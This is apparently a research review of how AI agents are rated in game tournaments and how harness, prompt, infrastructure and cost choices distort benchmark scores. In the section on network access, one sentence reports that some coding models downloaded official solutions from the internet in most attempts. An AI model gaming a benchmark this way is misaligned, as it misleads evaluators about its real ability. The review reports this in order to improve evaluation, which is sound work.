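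The Efficient ranking for Secret Mafia lists seven agents, and their appearances add up to 133 six-player games, so each game apparently included all but one of them. An agent from the team Order of the Phoenix played in 132 games and made errors in 111 of them, so the leading agents were repeatedly in games with the same faulty agent.

The leading agents all met the faulty agent about equally often, so its errors probably explain little of the order among them. The errors do help to explain the leaders' distance from the bottom, and they added luck to the results, because a faulty agent hurts whichever side it is assigned to. The top two ratings were close anyway, at 27.2 and 23.8 with a $\sigma$ of 2.8 each, which implies only about an 80% chance that the first-place agent was really better.

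Rating the agents again on only error-free games would be the obvious check, but each of the top Efficient agents had just one such game. The check is more promising in the Unlimited division, which had almost all of the final stage's 438 error-free Secret Mafia games. The organisers have released the full logs.

Forfeits distorted the Colonel Blotto results less, at least among the top three Efficient agents, which caused none in 446 games and gained only six from their opponents. The fourth-placed agent, from the team Corleone, won 40% of its 183 games, compared with 48% for the agent above it, but 71 of its roughly 73 wins were forfeits. The counts imply that all 71 came from the fifth-placed agent, which broke the rules in 77 of its 79 games. Corleone's agent won only about two of the 112 games that nobody forfeited. TrueSkill gives little credit for beating such a weak opponent, so it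 handled this fairly well, rating Corleone's agent 17.4 and the agent above it 29.8.

The Prisoner's Dilemma looks cleanest, but the organisers acknowledge that its zero in the table is partly an artefact, because the software turned invalid decisions into cooperation. An agent could therefore still lose points through a formatting failure if its opponent defected, but the failure would not end the game and give another player the win.

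Its ranking is also narrower than the name suggests, because it shows which agent was best at coming out ahead of the others. Only the player or players with the highest total won a game. If all three had regularly cooperated to the end, they would have tied and shared the win, but the Efficient agents' win rates imply almost exactly one winner per game. In2AI's agent came out ahead in 98% of its games.

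As a rule of thumb for other arenas, the organisers propose treating a high rank as a sign of robustness, not strategic skill, if more than about 30% of games contain an error and games that end early typically stop before half the expected length. They chose these thresholds to fit four games from one event, so other arenas may need different ones.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a more systematic remedy, modeling the chance that a game ends prematurely, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, separately from the chance of a win, draw or loss in games that finish. It uses about 38,000 matches from TextArena, the platform on which MindGames ran. Readers need both estimates because an agent that breaks down mainly in difficult positions will look better than it is if only completed games are counted. The method covers two-player games, so it would have to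 be extended to handle Secret Mafia.

### A frozen pool for later agents

The live competition is over, but the organisers have released a reference pool, MG-Ref, against which anyone can rate a new agent. It contains agents from the top three Efficient teams for the three-game ranking and from the top four for Secret Mafia. All are small open-weight systems that a group with suitable hardware can run itself. The organisers also wanted references that rarely cause errors, though one of the three used for Codenames gave illegal clues in a quarter of its games.

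A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule:

- 30 games of Colonel Blotto, five from each side against each of the three references.
- 36 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with every pair of references in every seating order.
- 36 games of Codenames, nine in each of the four team roles.
- 96 games of Secret Mafia, with one of the four references duplicated each time to fill the sixth seat.

Fixed seeds determine the seating, roles and match order. The new agent starts at TrueSkill's usual rating of 25, and only its rating changes. The reference agents keep their ratings from the final stage, so two groups that never communicate can place their agents on the same scale, which is necessary for combining their results.

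The seeds don't control what the agents write, so two passes through the schedule can still give different scores. The samples are also small. An agent that wins 20 of its 30 Colonel Blotto games has a 95% interval for its win rate of about 49% to 81%, too wide to show that it is better than the pool. The organisers warn that the Secret Mafia rating is only a local estimate, because the four references and the new agent make just five distinct players. They think stable ratings need more than 15.

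MG-Ref will probably also become too easy. Its members are small models from 2025, and if a new agent beats them nearly every time, the results show that it is stronger than the pool but not by how much. To compare two such agents, evaluators would need to have them play each other or a harder pool.

### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) applied the Plackett–Luce model to a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven language models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make public pitches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 language models.

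| Model | Rank | Games | Wins | Skill | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 152 | 68 | 5.64 | 3.73 to 7.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 249 | 77 | 3.10 | 2.07 to 4.57 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 3 | 249 | 69 | 2.86 | 1.84 to 4.21 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.37 to 4.67 |
| GPT-5.4-pro | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.02 to 3.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23 | 199 | 21 | 0.81 | 0.45 to 1.33 |

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true skill with 95% probability, if the rating model is right. GPT-5.5's interval overlaps slightly with GPT-5.2's, but Murphy's estimates imply a 99.8% probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled. The order of second and third place is much less certain, with about a 66% probability of being correct.

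The intervals are wide despite the many games partly because the ratings use only the winner of each game and ignore who came second. Ranks can also mislead when a model has played very few games. Murphy's method starts every model at an expected skill of 1. GPT-5.4-pro lost its only game, which hardly changed that value, so it ranks above Kimi K2.5, which played 199.

Murphy removed some models because they kept losing, cost too much or had unreliable providers, but kept their games in the data. A model removed for poor results after an unlucky start never plays the later games that might have raised its rating. Removing losing models also means that newer models face stronger opponents. The rating formula corrects for this as long as a model's skill stays the same whoever it plays against.

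Murphy's own data cast doubt on that condition. In finals between models from two different providers, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 11.8. The estimate was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists. The estimates for Google (10.4), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) were also positive, but none is clearly different from zero. Since the players are anonymous, jurors may be responding to a familiar style of argument, although the votes alone can't show this.

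By a rough calculation, drawing two of the five jurors from one finalist's provider could raise that finalist's chance of winning from 50% to about 62%. This assumes that jurors vote independently, that neutral jurors are equally likely to choose either finalist, and that the two jurors favour their provider's model by 15.7 points. A model's results therefore depend on how many models from the same provider are in the pool, but Plackett–Luce gives it a single skill value, whichever models are at the table. Murphy acknowledges that the finding calls the scoring model into question.

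The top four models all come from OpenAI, so some of their lead over other providers' models may reflect jurors' preference for models from their own provider. That preference is a much less likely explanation for GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both should benefit from it. One could test this by fitting a statistical model with an extra term for shared providers to the game logs. Murphy has released the logs and the analysis code, so outsiders can reanalyse Agent Island. To reproduce it, they need the software that runs the games, which Murphy planned to release later.

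### Kaggle Game Arena

Unlike Agent Island, Kaggle Game Arena publishes its harnesses and game environments as open source, so another group can inspect exactly how a model receives the board and how the software reads its moves. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, launched it in August 2025, so it isn't independent of the developers in the way the other tournaments are. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and the social deduction game Werewolf, though rivals can at least use the open code to check the conditions.

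According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the launch included a knockout exhibition between eight models, but the ranking came from a separate schedule in which every model played every other more than a hundred times. Knockouts are a poor measure of skill. A model that wins 65% of its games against every rival would win all three rounds of a single-game knockout only 27% of the time, but it would almost never finish behind one of those rivals over a hundred games.

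An all-play-all schedule also removes the problem of unequal opposition, since every model plays every other model equally often. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. At 100 games per pair, 10 models need 4,500 games and 49 models need 117,600. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) reduced this number with a scheduler that gives fewer games to pairs whose order is already clear. In the eight non-team games of the paper's suite, the scheduler saved about 62% of the matches.

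*Game Arena* (2026) describes a different measure for each game. Chess uses Elo ratings from a Bradley–Terry fit. Poker uses the average amount won per 100 hands, in units of the big blind (a forced bet), over 900,000 hands, because luck in the cards would hide the differences between models in a small sample. Werewolf uses a rating based on game theory. Such ratings typically weight opponents so that near-identical entrants don't count many times over, as the copies of (7, 7, 6) did in the Colonel Blotto example. Ordinary all-play-all results don't include this weighting. They are fair to everyone in the field, but they describe performance against that particular field.

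### When models retire

Every long-running tournament loses models, which can break the chain of games that ratings depend on. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer.

Ratings cannot compare old models with new ones if the new models play only each other. Retirement alone does not cause this problem, because a retired model's old games stay in the data. Suppose A and B played many games and retired, and C and D then joined and played only each other. The data show how A compares with B and how C compares with D, but multiplying the skills of C and D by ten would fit every result equally well. Any published ranking of A and B against C and D is therefore arbitrary. A few games between B and C would make the comparison possible, but it would be imprecise.

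Each group must also have at least one win against the other, however the models are divided into two groups. Otherwise the best fit pushes the two groups' skills infinitely far apart. Several models in Agent Island never won a game, and a plain fit would have given them a skill of zero. Murphy's starting assumption about skill keeps their estimates finite.

Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with seven models of known skill and 2,000 games. When every model could meet every other, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When they restricted which models could meet, the ranking from the same number of games had the bottom four in the wrong order. The simulation shows that sparse links can distort a ranking, but not that Chatbot Arena's own record had split.

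Tournaments can guard against this by keeping some opponents in the pool permanently. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) does so for the strategy game StarCraft. Each language model has an hour to write a program that plays the game. These programs then play each other, as well as nine competitive programs written by people and three simple demonstration programs. The benchmark sets the strongest human-written program at 100 on its scale and the weakest demonstration program at 0. Both are ordinary software that anyone can keep unchanged, so later models can be rated on the same scale.

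McPheeters also had each of the ten models write five programs and reported their average rating instead of the best one. Persuasion games such as Agent Island have no ready equivalent of these fixed opponents. The closest substitute is an open-weight model that the organisers store and run themselves, as in MG-Ref.

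## Experiments that change only the harness

A tournament rates whole agents, so the winner may have a better model or just a better harness, which is the software around the model. To separate the two, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses and compare the results task by task. Only the tasks where the outcomes differ help to tell the harnesses apart. To separate a harness's general quality from its fit with one model, researchers need to repeat the experiment with several models.

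Nearly all of the experiments below use a single agent that writes or repairs software, so applying their results to groups of agents is an inference. Harness effects could well be larger in groups, because agents that share a chat fill each other's context windows, and because one agent's invalid replies can give an opponent the win, as happened in Secret Mafia. The experiments don't test this.

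### The claim that the harness matters more than the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often changes the score more than the model does when the tasks are long and the models are about equally capable. The paper calls this the Binding Constraint Thesis. It reasons that a model receives only the context that the harness builds, including anything from earlier steps and any report of an error. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it still can't correct those that the harness doesn't report.

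Zhang and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix real problems in software projects, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. These figures come from a page by Morph, a company that sells a search add-on for coding agents. On the same page, Morph credits the add-on with reversing the order of two models. On another leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when it moved from a harness built for coding to a generalist one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can't isolate a cause, since different teams built the harnesses with different budgets.

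They therefore ran their own experiment, with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked software repairs. The minimal harness had no retries and no way to shorten a long context. The improved one had both, and the full one added self-checks and could return to an earlier state. Each score in the table is the average pass rate over two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
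|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

All three models improved at each step, by 8.5 to 13 points in total, so the harness clearly mattered here. Zhang and colleagues also report that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio is much less informative, because they chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and designed very different harnesses, which would produce a high ratio in almost any experiment.

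The differences between the models may also be due to chance alone. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points between runs on all 500 tasks. That corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 points for the average of two such runs. Three equally good models would then show a variance of about 3.8 between their scores, which is more than the average variance of 2.4 that Zhang and colleagues measured.

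The same problem affects their count of ranking reversals. They compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Six is the maximum possible with three harnesses, but equally good models would produce 4.5 reversals on average. Two of the orderings depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

The thesis also covers only "comparable" models, and Zhang and colleagues concede that they have no independent test of comparability. If a study finds large differences between models, a defender can reply that those models weren't comparable. The thesis is more useful as a warning about the top of a leaderboard, where entries are often only a few points apart.

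### Swapping one finished product for another

People who run public evaluations usually choose between finished products, which differ from each other much less than a stripped-down harness differs from a full one.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. They also reran every model in at least one harness without changing anything, a check that most earlier comparisons lacked. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted 445 others. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models solved in each run.

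| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |

In the first runs of HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode, a gap of 11 points. In the second runs, all three harnesses solved 24 tasks each. A group that ran each harness only once could have published the 11-point gap as a harness effect.

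Across all seven models, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. Liu and Han also used the two Qwen models to look for tasks that suited a particular harness. Among the tasks on which two harnesses disagreed in both runs, the same harness succeeded both times on five and the successful harness changed on seven, about what chance would produce.

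The larger task set allows tighter limits on the differences between harnesses. In eight of the 12 comparisons of two harnesses on the same model, the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Although Claude Code is much more complex than mini-SWE-agent, their scores differed by only 0.2 points when averaged over four models, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. This is probably because Claude Code asks the model to continue when a reply hits the maximum length, and OpenCode doesn't. The limit cut off 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising it on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports this explanation but is not conclusive (p = 0.076).

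OpenCode did best with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, beating mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. It did so in both runs, so the difference is probably not all luck. But this is the largest of 21 such differences, and on the other 445 tasks the lead was under 2 points.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found similar pass rates in a smaller experiment. They ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, once on each of 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. The largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, had a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points, and the intervals for the other gaps all included zero. The numbers are a little uncertain, because in four of the six model-harness combinations the paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved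 tasks than its pass rates imply.

Larger shifts appeared on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang) ran three models in the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. Changing the harness moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks in each harness, once each, so a shift of 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment is interesting mainly because another language model plays the customer, which makes it the closest of these studies to a multi-agent evaluation. It justifies a larger test, but it can't show that harnesses matter more when two models interact.

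### Different tasks, different winners

An average difference near zero doesn't always mean that two harnesses perform alike. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the common assumption that a model works best in its own developer's harness. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, then compared each with the same model in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with many models. Each comparison used 80 private tasks with two runs per task.

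The developer's harness scored 1.25 points lower with Opus (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). Neither harness scored consistently higher, though the intervals are consistent with differences of several points in either direction.

For Opus, the average combined two opposite results. On 61 tasks from real code repositories, Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points (interval −17.2 to −0.8). On 19 programming-contest problems, it led by 23.7 points (+2.6 to +44.7). The average therefore depends on the share of contest problems, which was 24%. At 35%, Anthropic's harness would have been about 2 points ahead overall.

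Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample. When he shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time, but that calculation doesn't account for other divisions he might have tried. GPT-5.5's results couldn't confirm the pattern because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses. LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* reports a similar reversal for Opus 4.8. With a harness called Pi, the model scored 4.6 points higher than with Claude Code on short biology tasks but 4.8 points lower on long ones. Gaps of that size could easily be noise, so this is weak support for the pattern.

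The rule for grading unfinished work mattered nearly as much as the type of task, and two groups that ran the same experiment with different rules could disagree about which harness won. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed at that point. With Opus, the neutral harness hit the limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those had already produced a correct solution. Anthropic's harness hit it once, without a correct solution. In one planning document, Arjmandi had intended to count timeouts as failures. Under that rule, the neutral harness would have fallen from 50.0% to 43.1%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by almost 6 points instead of trailing by 1.

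### Small context windows and weak baselines

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports the largest improvement in a controlled experiment, which compared two settings of one harness. The plain setting showed the model its entire history and ended the run when that history no longer fit in the context window. The managed setting shortened old tool results as the window filled, kept the newest four in full, and prompted the model to change approach if it kept repeating a failed command.

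Lewis gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task in each setting. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, context management raised the average share of failing tests that the model fixed from 28% to 49%. The table shows how many tasks it solved completely.

| Context window (tokens) | Plain | Managed | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
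| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 (+10.7 to +23.7) |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 (+0.6 to +13.0) |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to +4.7) |

Lewis did not repeat any runs, but chance is a poor explanation for the result in the smallest window. Random variation would change outcomes in both directions, but 34 tasks were solved only in the managed setting and five only in the plain one. Three other models also solved more tasks with management, though one model's gain, from 16 to 25, could be chance.

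The advantage disappeared in the largest window, where almost no run filled the available space. Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so other changes may have contributed to the trend, but it has a simple and plausible explanation. In a small window, runs in the plain setting often stopped before the work was done. Runs in the managed setting took about twice as many turns, so part of their advantage came from being able to keep working.

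This accounts for much of the disagreement between the studies. Claude Code and OpenCode already shorten long histories automatically. mini-SWE-agent doesn't, but this rarely hurts its results much when the context window is large. With Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of space in 11 of 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too. Comparisons between these harnesses therefore show little of Lewis's effect.

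Very large differences in the literature tend to involve a harness that lacks something basic. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness had no retries. Liu and Han cite an extreme case from another study, where the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That result is a good reason to check the connection before blaming a model, but it is of little use for comparing two harnesses that both work.

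How much the harness matters probably also depends on the model's ability. Epoch AI considers scaffold effects especially large for weaker models, and Lewis used compressed models small enough to run locally. Liu and Han summarise another study in which capable models did as well with only a command line as with a richer set of tools.

Community experiments with several agents may be closer to Lewis's small window than to the large one. If ten agents write to one chat and each reads everything, the history grows roughly ten times as fast as it would for one agent alone. AI Village agents have to compress their memory after 40 actions. The harness's method of discarding history could therefore matter a good deal in such experiments, even if it hardly affects a single coding agent with a large window.

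### Tokens and money

Costs differ more between harnesses than pass rates do. Liu and Han found that with some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. With that model, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and the extra spending brought no detectable improvement.

Agents resend their instructions and history to the model at every step, so small differences add up. Claude Code starts each request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode with 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent with 800. But the harness with the shortest starting prompt doesn't always use the fewest tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on the hard tasks, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three. Updates can also increase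 token use. Liu and Han cite a study in which it nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, with no significant gain in score.

Vats and Golev report a far larger gap. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000, a ratio of about 40 to 1. They consider the ratio robust because both harnesses report a token total.

The Goose total is hard to believe. It averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, less than mini-SWE-agent's opening instructions alone, for a harness that Vats and Golev describe as heavyweight. OpenCode averages about 26,000. Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the text that Goose resends. Providers store, or cache, recently processed text and charge less to read it again, and some software excludes cached tokens from its count. In Arjmandi's runs with Opus, about 97% of the input came from the cache. At that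 rate, counting cached tokens for one harness but not the other would alone make their totals differ by a factor of more than 30. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which both include cached tokens, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

Arjmandi made a related mistake and corrected it. Anthropic's software excludes cached tokens from its input count, while the neutral harness's software includes them. His accounting program added the cached tokens in both cases, so it counted them twice for the neutral harness. It recorded a run with 1,000 input tokens, including 900 read from the cache and 50 newly stored there, as 1,950.

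The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported that the neutral harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. The September revision gives ratios of 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Arjmandi checked the new figures against the balances of the accounts that paid for the runs. The OpenAI figures agreed within 4%, but the Anthropic figures omitted more than a quarter of the spending, probably because 58 runs had ended without recording their usage. Depending on which harness those runs belonged to, the true ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it is unclear which harness was cheaper with that model.

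Any other group that pays for its own model access could easily run the same check by comparing its token records with the bill, preferably using a separate account for each harness.

### Memory, processors and network access

The computer an agent works on also affects its score. An agent may install packages, compile programs and run tests, and the system can stop this work partway through if it exceeds the memory limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) varied such limits across six settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Scores were 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest (p < 0.01).

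That gap seems to have two causes. According to a summary by ZenML, allowing up to about three times the resources a task specifies mainly prevents spurious failures. Beyond that, extra resources help agents solve tasks they would otherwise fail. An evaluator can therefore justify a moderate allowance, which removes a fault from the test, more readily than an unlimited one, which also makes the test easier. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points. The advice makes most sense for scores from different groups, since entrants on identical machines share the same limits.

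Terminal-Bench's organisers found similar problems in their own tasks. Their May 2026 release notes list eight tasks that had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now sets its resource limits by Anthropic's method, which is to run each task with ample resources and then choose a limit that doesn't affect the results.

Defects in benchmark tasks distort scores more than rankings when every agent faces the same defects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the order of 19 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A group that tests all its agents on the same faulty version may therefore still rank them correctly, but comparing a score from the old version with one from the repaired version could introduce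 an error of up to 12 points.

Network access is harder to treat as a condition that affects all agents equally, because some exploit it more than others. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from the internet in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all connections except the one to the model. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reran two benchmarks after removing each project's version history and restricting network access. Claude Opus 4.8's score on one of them fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If two harnesses differ only in whether the agent can search the web, the agent may therefore find existing solutions more often in one than in the other.

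### A leaderboard of harnesses

Each entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is a harness. Most of the recent submissions are for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The leaderboard lists each entry's design, score and cost, but has no column for the model.

| Entry (2026) | Design | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho, July | One conversation per game, with a helper that writes a testable model of the game | 100.0% | $2,986 |
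| baseline1, July | Coding agent that writes and checks a program imitating the game | 99.0% | $400 |
| OPINE-World, July | One agent plays while another rewrites a program imitating the game | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| DreamTeam, May | Six agent roles with shared files | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw, May | General harness with memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |

Tycho scored 100% and OpenClaw scored 5.2%, at almost the same cost. The harness may not explain the whole difference, because the entries are more than two months apart and may use different models. Both scores are also self-reported, on a public set of games. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify such scores and asks the community to examine the submissions. If the reported scores are right, these games are solvable with a suitable harness. The list can't show which part of the design made the difference, or whether two agents work better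 than six.

An author's knowledge of the games can also enter the harness. ARC Prize requires entries to be general-purpose, but it also lists its own Human Intelligence Harness, which it describes as having "maximum human intelligence" built in and which scored 95.3%. The same concern applies, less strongly, to any harness improved by repeated testing on public games. Testing on a private set of new games would show how much of the improvement carries over, and running the top harnesses with the same model would make their designs comparable.

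### One standard harness or the best one for each model

Epoch AI usually considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent sufficient for comparing models, but it recommends a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out what the most capable systems can do. Adjusting the harness for each model can be less fair than it sounds, because the adjustments can become tailored to the test itself and the model whose harness gets the most attention gains an advantage.

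A standard harness can still favour one model over another. Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 8.5 points on Liu and Han's larger task set when both used Claude Code. The lead shrank to 3.5 points in OpenCode, probably because of the cut-off replies. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models fine-tuned on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

For the leading models, the bias seems smaller than people often assume. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses on the hard tasks, and only about 2 points better on the larger set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. Arjmandi's averages also suggest a small bias. All of this evidence comes from programming tasks, but it suggests that a group with little money can use a good standard harness without putting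 most models at a large disadvantage.

A standard harness can also do so much of the work that it hides differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, their own test of collecting data from an unreliable service. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then had seven models do all of that work themselves on one task, five times each. With the original harness, every model had submitted perfectly correct data. Without its help, four models still did, GPT-4o's average fell to 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero.

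How much the harness should do depends on what the evaluators want to measure. A harness that turns every invalid move into a legal one helps them compare agents' strategies, but it hides whether an agent can follow the rules. If the harness corrects nothing, the results reflect both strategy and the ability to follow rules.

Zhang and colleagues accept either a fixed harness for every model or a design that varies the harness, as long as the evaluators disclose which harness they used. The smallest design that varies the harness has two models and two harnesses, with everything else held constant. Liu and Han's results suggest adding at least one rerun, because an apparent interaction between model and harness may otherwise be an accident like the one that gave HY4-Preview its 11-point gap.

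A tournament could apply the same idea by having two divisions. In the first, entrants would supply only a model and the organisers would run it in a common harness, much as Kaggle Game Arena does. In the second, entrants would supply complete agents. If the organisers also entered the agents from the first division in the second, they could see how much a team's own software added to the same model against the same opponents. None of the studies above measured this for agents that compete with each other.

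## Experiments that change only the prompt or memory

Swapping one harness for another, as in the tau-bench comparison, usually changes both the code and the text. Researchers can also keep the code fixed and change only the text. A second group that writes its own instructions also changes the text, though without intending to test the effect, much as Nof1 did when it reworded its trading prompt.

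### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, varied three kinds of text in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The model played against four fixed strategies or a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition. The May paper concentrates on GPT-5.2. The October follow-up, cited earlier for its comparison of a plain and a descriptive persona, has fuller figures for four models.

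The persona is a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Ye and colleagues wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose. That is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so the model must have cooperated with prose and defected with the table in practically every round. Its earnings with bullets imply that it defected about 27% of the time.

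The bulleted version is the descriptive persona from the earlier comparison. It cut GPT-5.2's cooperation against a copy of itself from 98% to 23%, while the table left it at 97%. The table produced the least cooperative play against fixed strategies, so a group that tested only fixed opponents would have worried about the table instead of the bulleted version.

The table below shows changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points. "ns" marks differences that Ye and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. They did not run this test on the two fixed-strategy rows, which show the average absolute change.

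| Change in the text | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets, against a copy | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table, against a copy | −1.2 (ns) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Prose to bullets, fixed strategies | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Prose to table, fixed strategies | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Neutral to moral framing, against a copy | +19.3 | +0.8 (ns) | −9.0 (ns) | +2.2 |
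| Neutral to risk framing, against a copy | +4.7 (ns) | +3.3 | −7.5 (ns) | −6.7 |
| Largest effect of memory format, against a copy | 6.2 | 2.7 (ns) | 13.8 (ns) | 1.0 (ns) |

Unlike switching to bullets, switching the prompt from prose to a table had less effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 when they played copies of themselves than when they played fixed strategies. Playing against another model therefore doesn't always amplify the effect of wording.

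Ye and colleagues also gave the model different instructions in the two settings. They told it that its opponent followed a fixed policy in the one-agent setting, and that its opponent was another model with the same prompt framing in the two-agent setting. Exploiting a fixed policy makes sense, but a player who expects its opponent to reason the same way has some reason to cooperate. These instructions may therefore explain part of the difference in results between the settings. Using the same neutral description of the opponent in both would show how much.

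In May, Ye and colleagues described DeepSeek-V3.2 as essentially unaffected by persona format, based on a shift of about 1 point between prose and bullets. A table format later produced a shift of 7.7 points. The largest observed shift can grow but not shrink as researchers try more formats, so a small shift between two formats is weak evidence that a model is unaffected by format.

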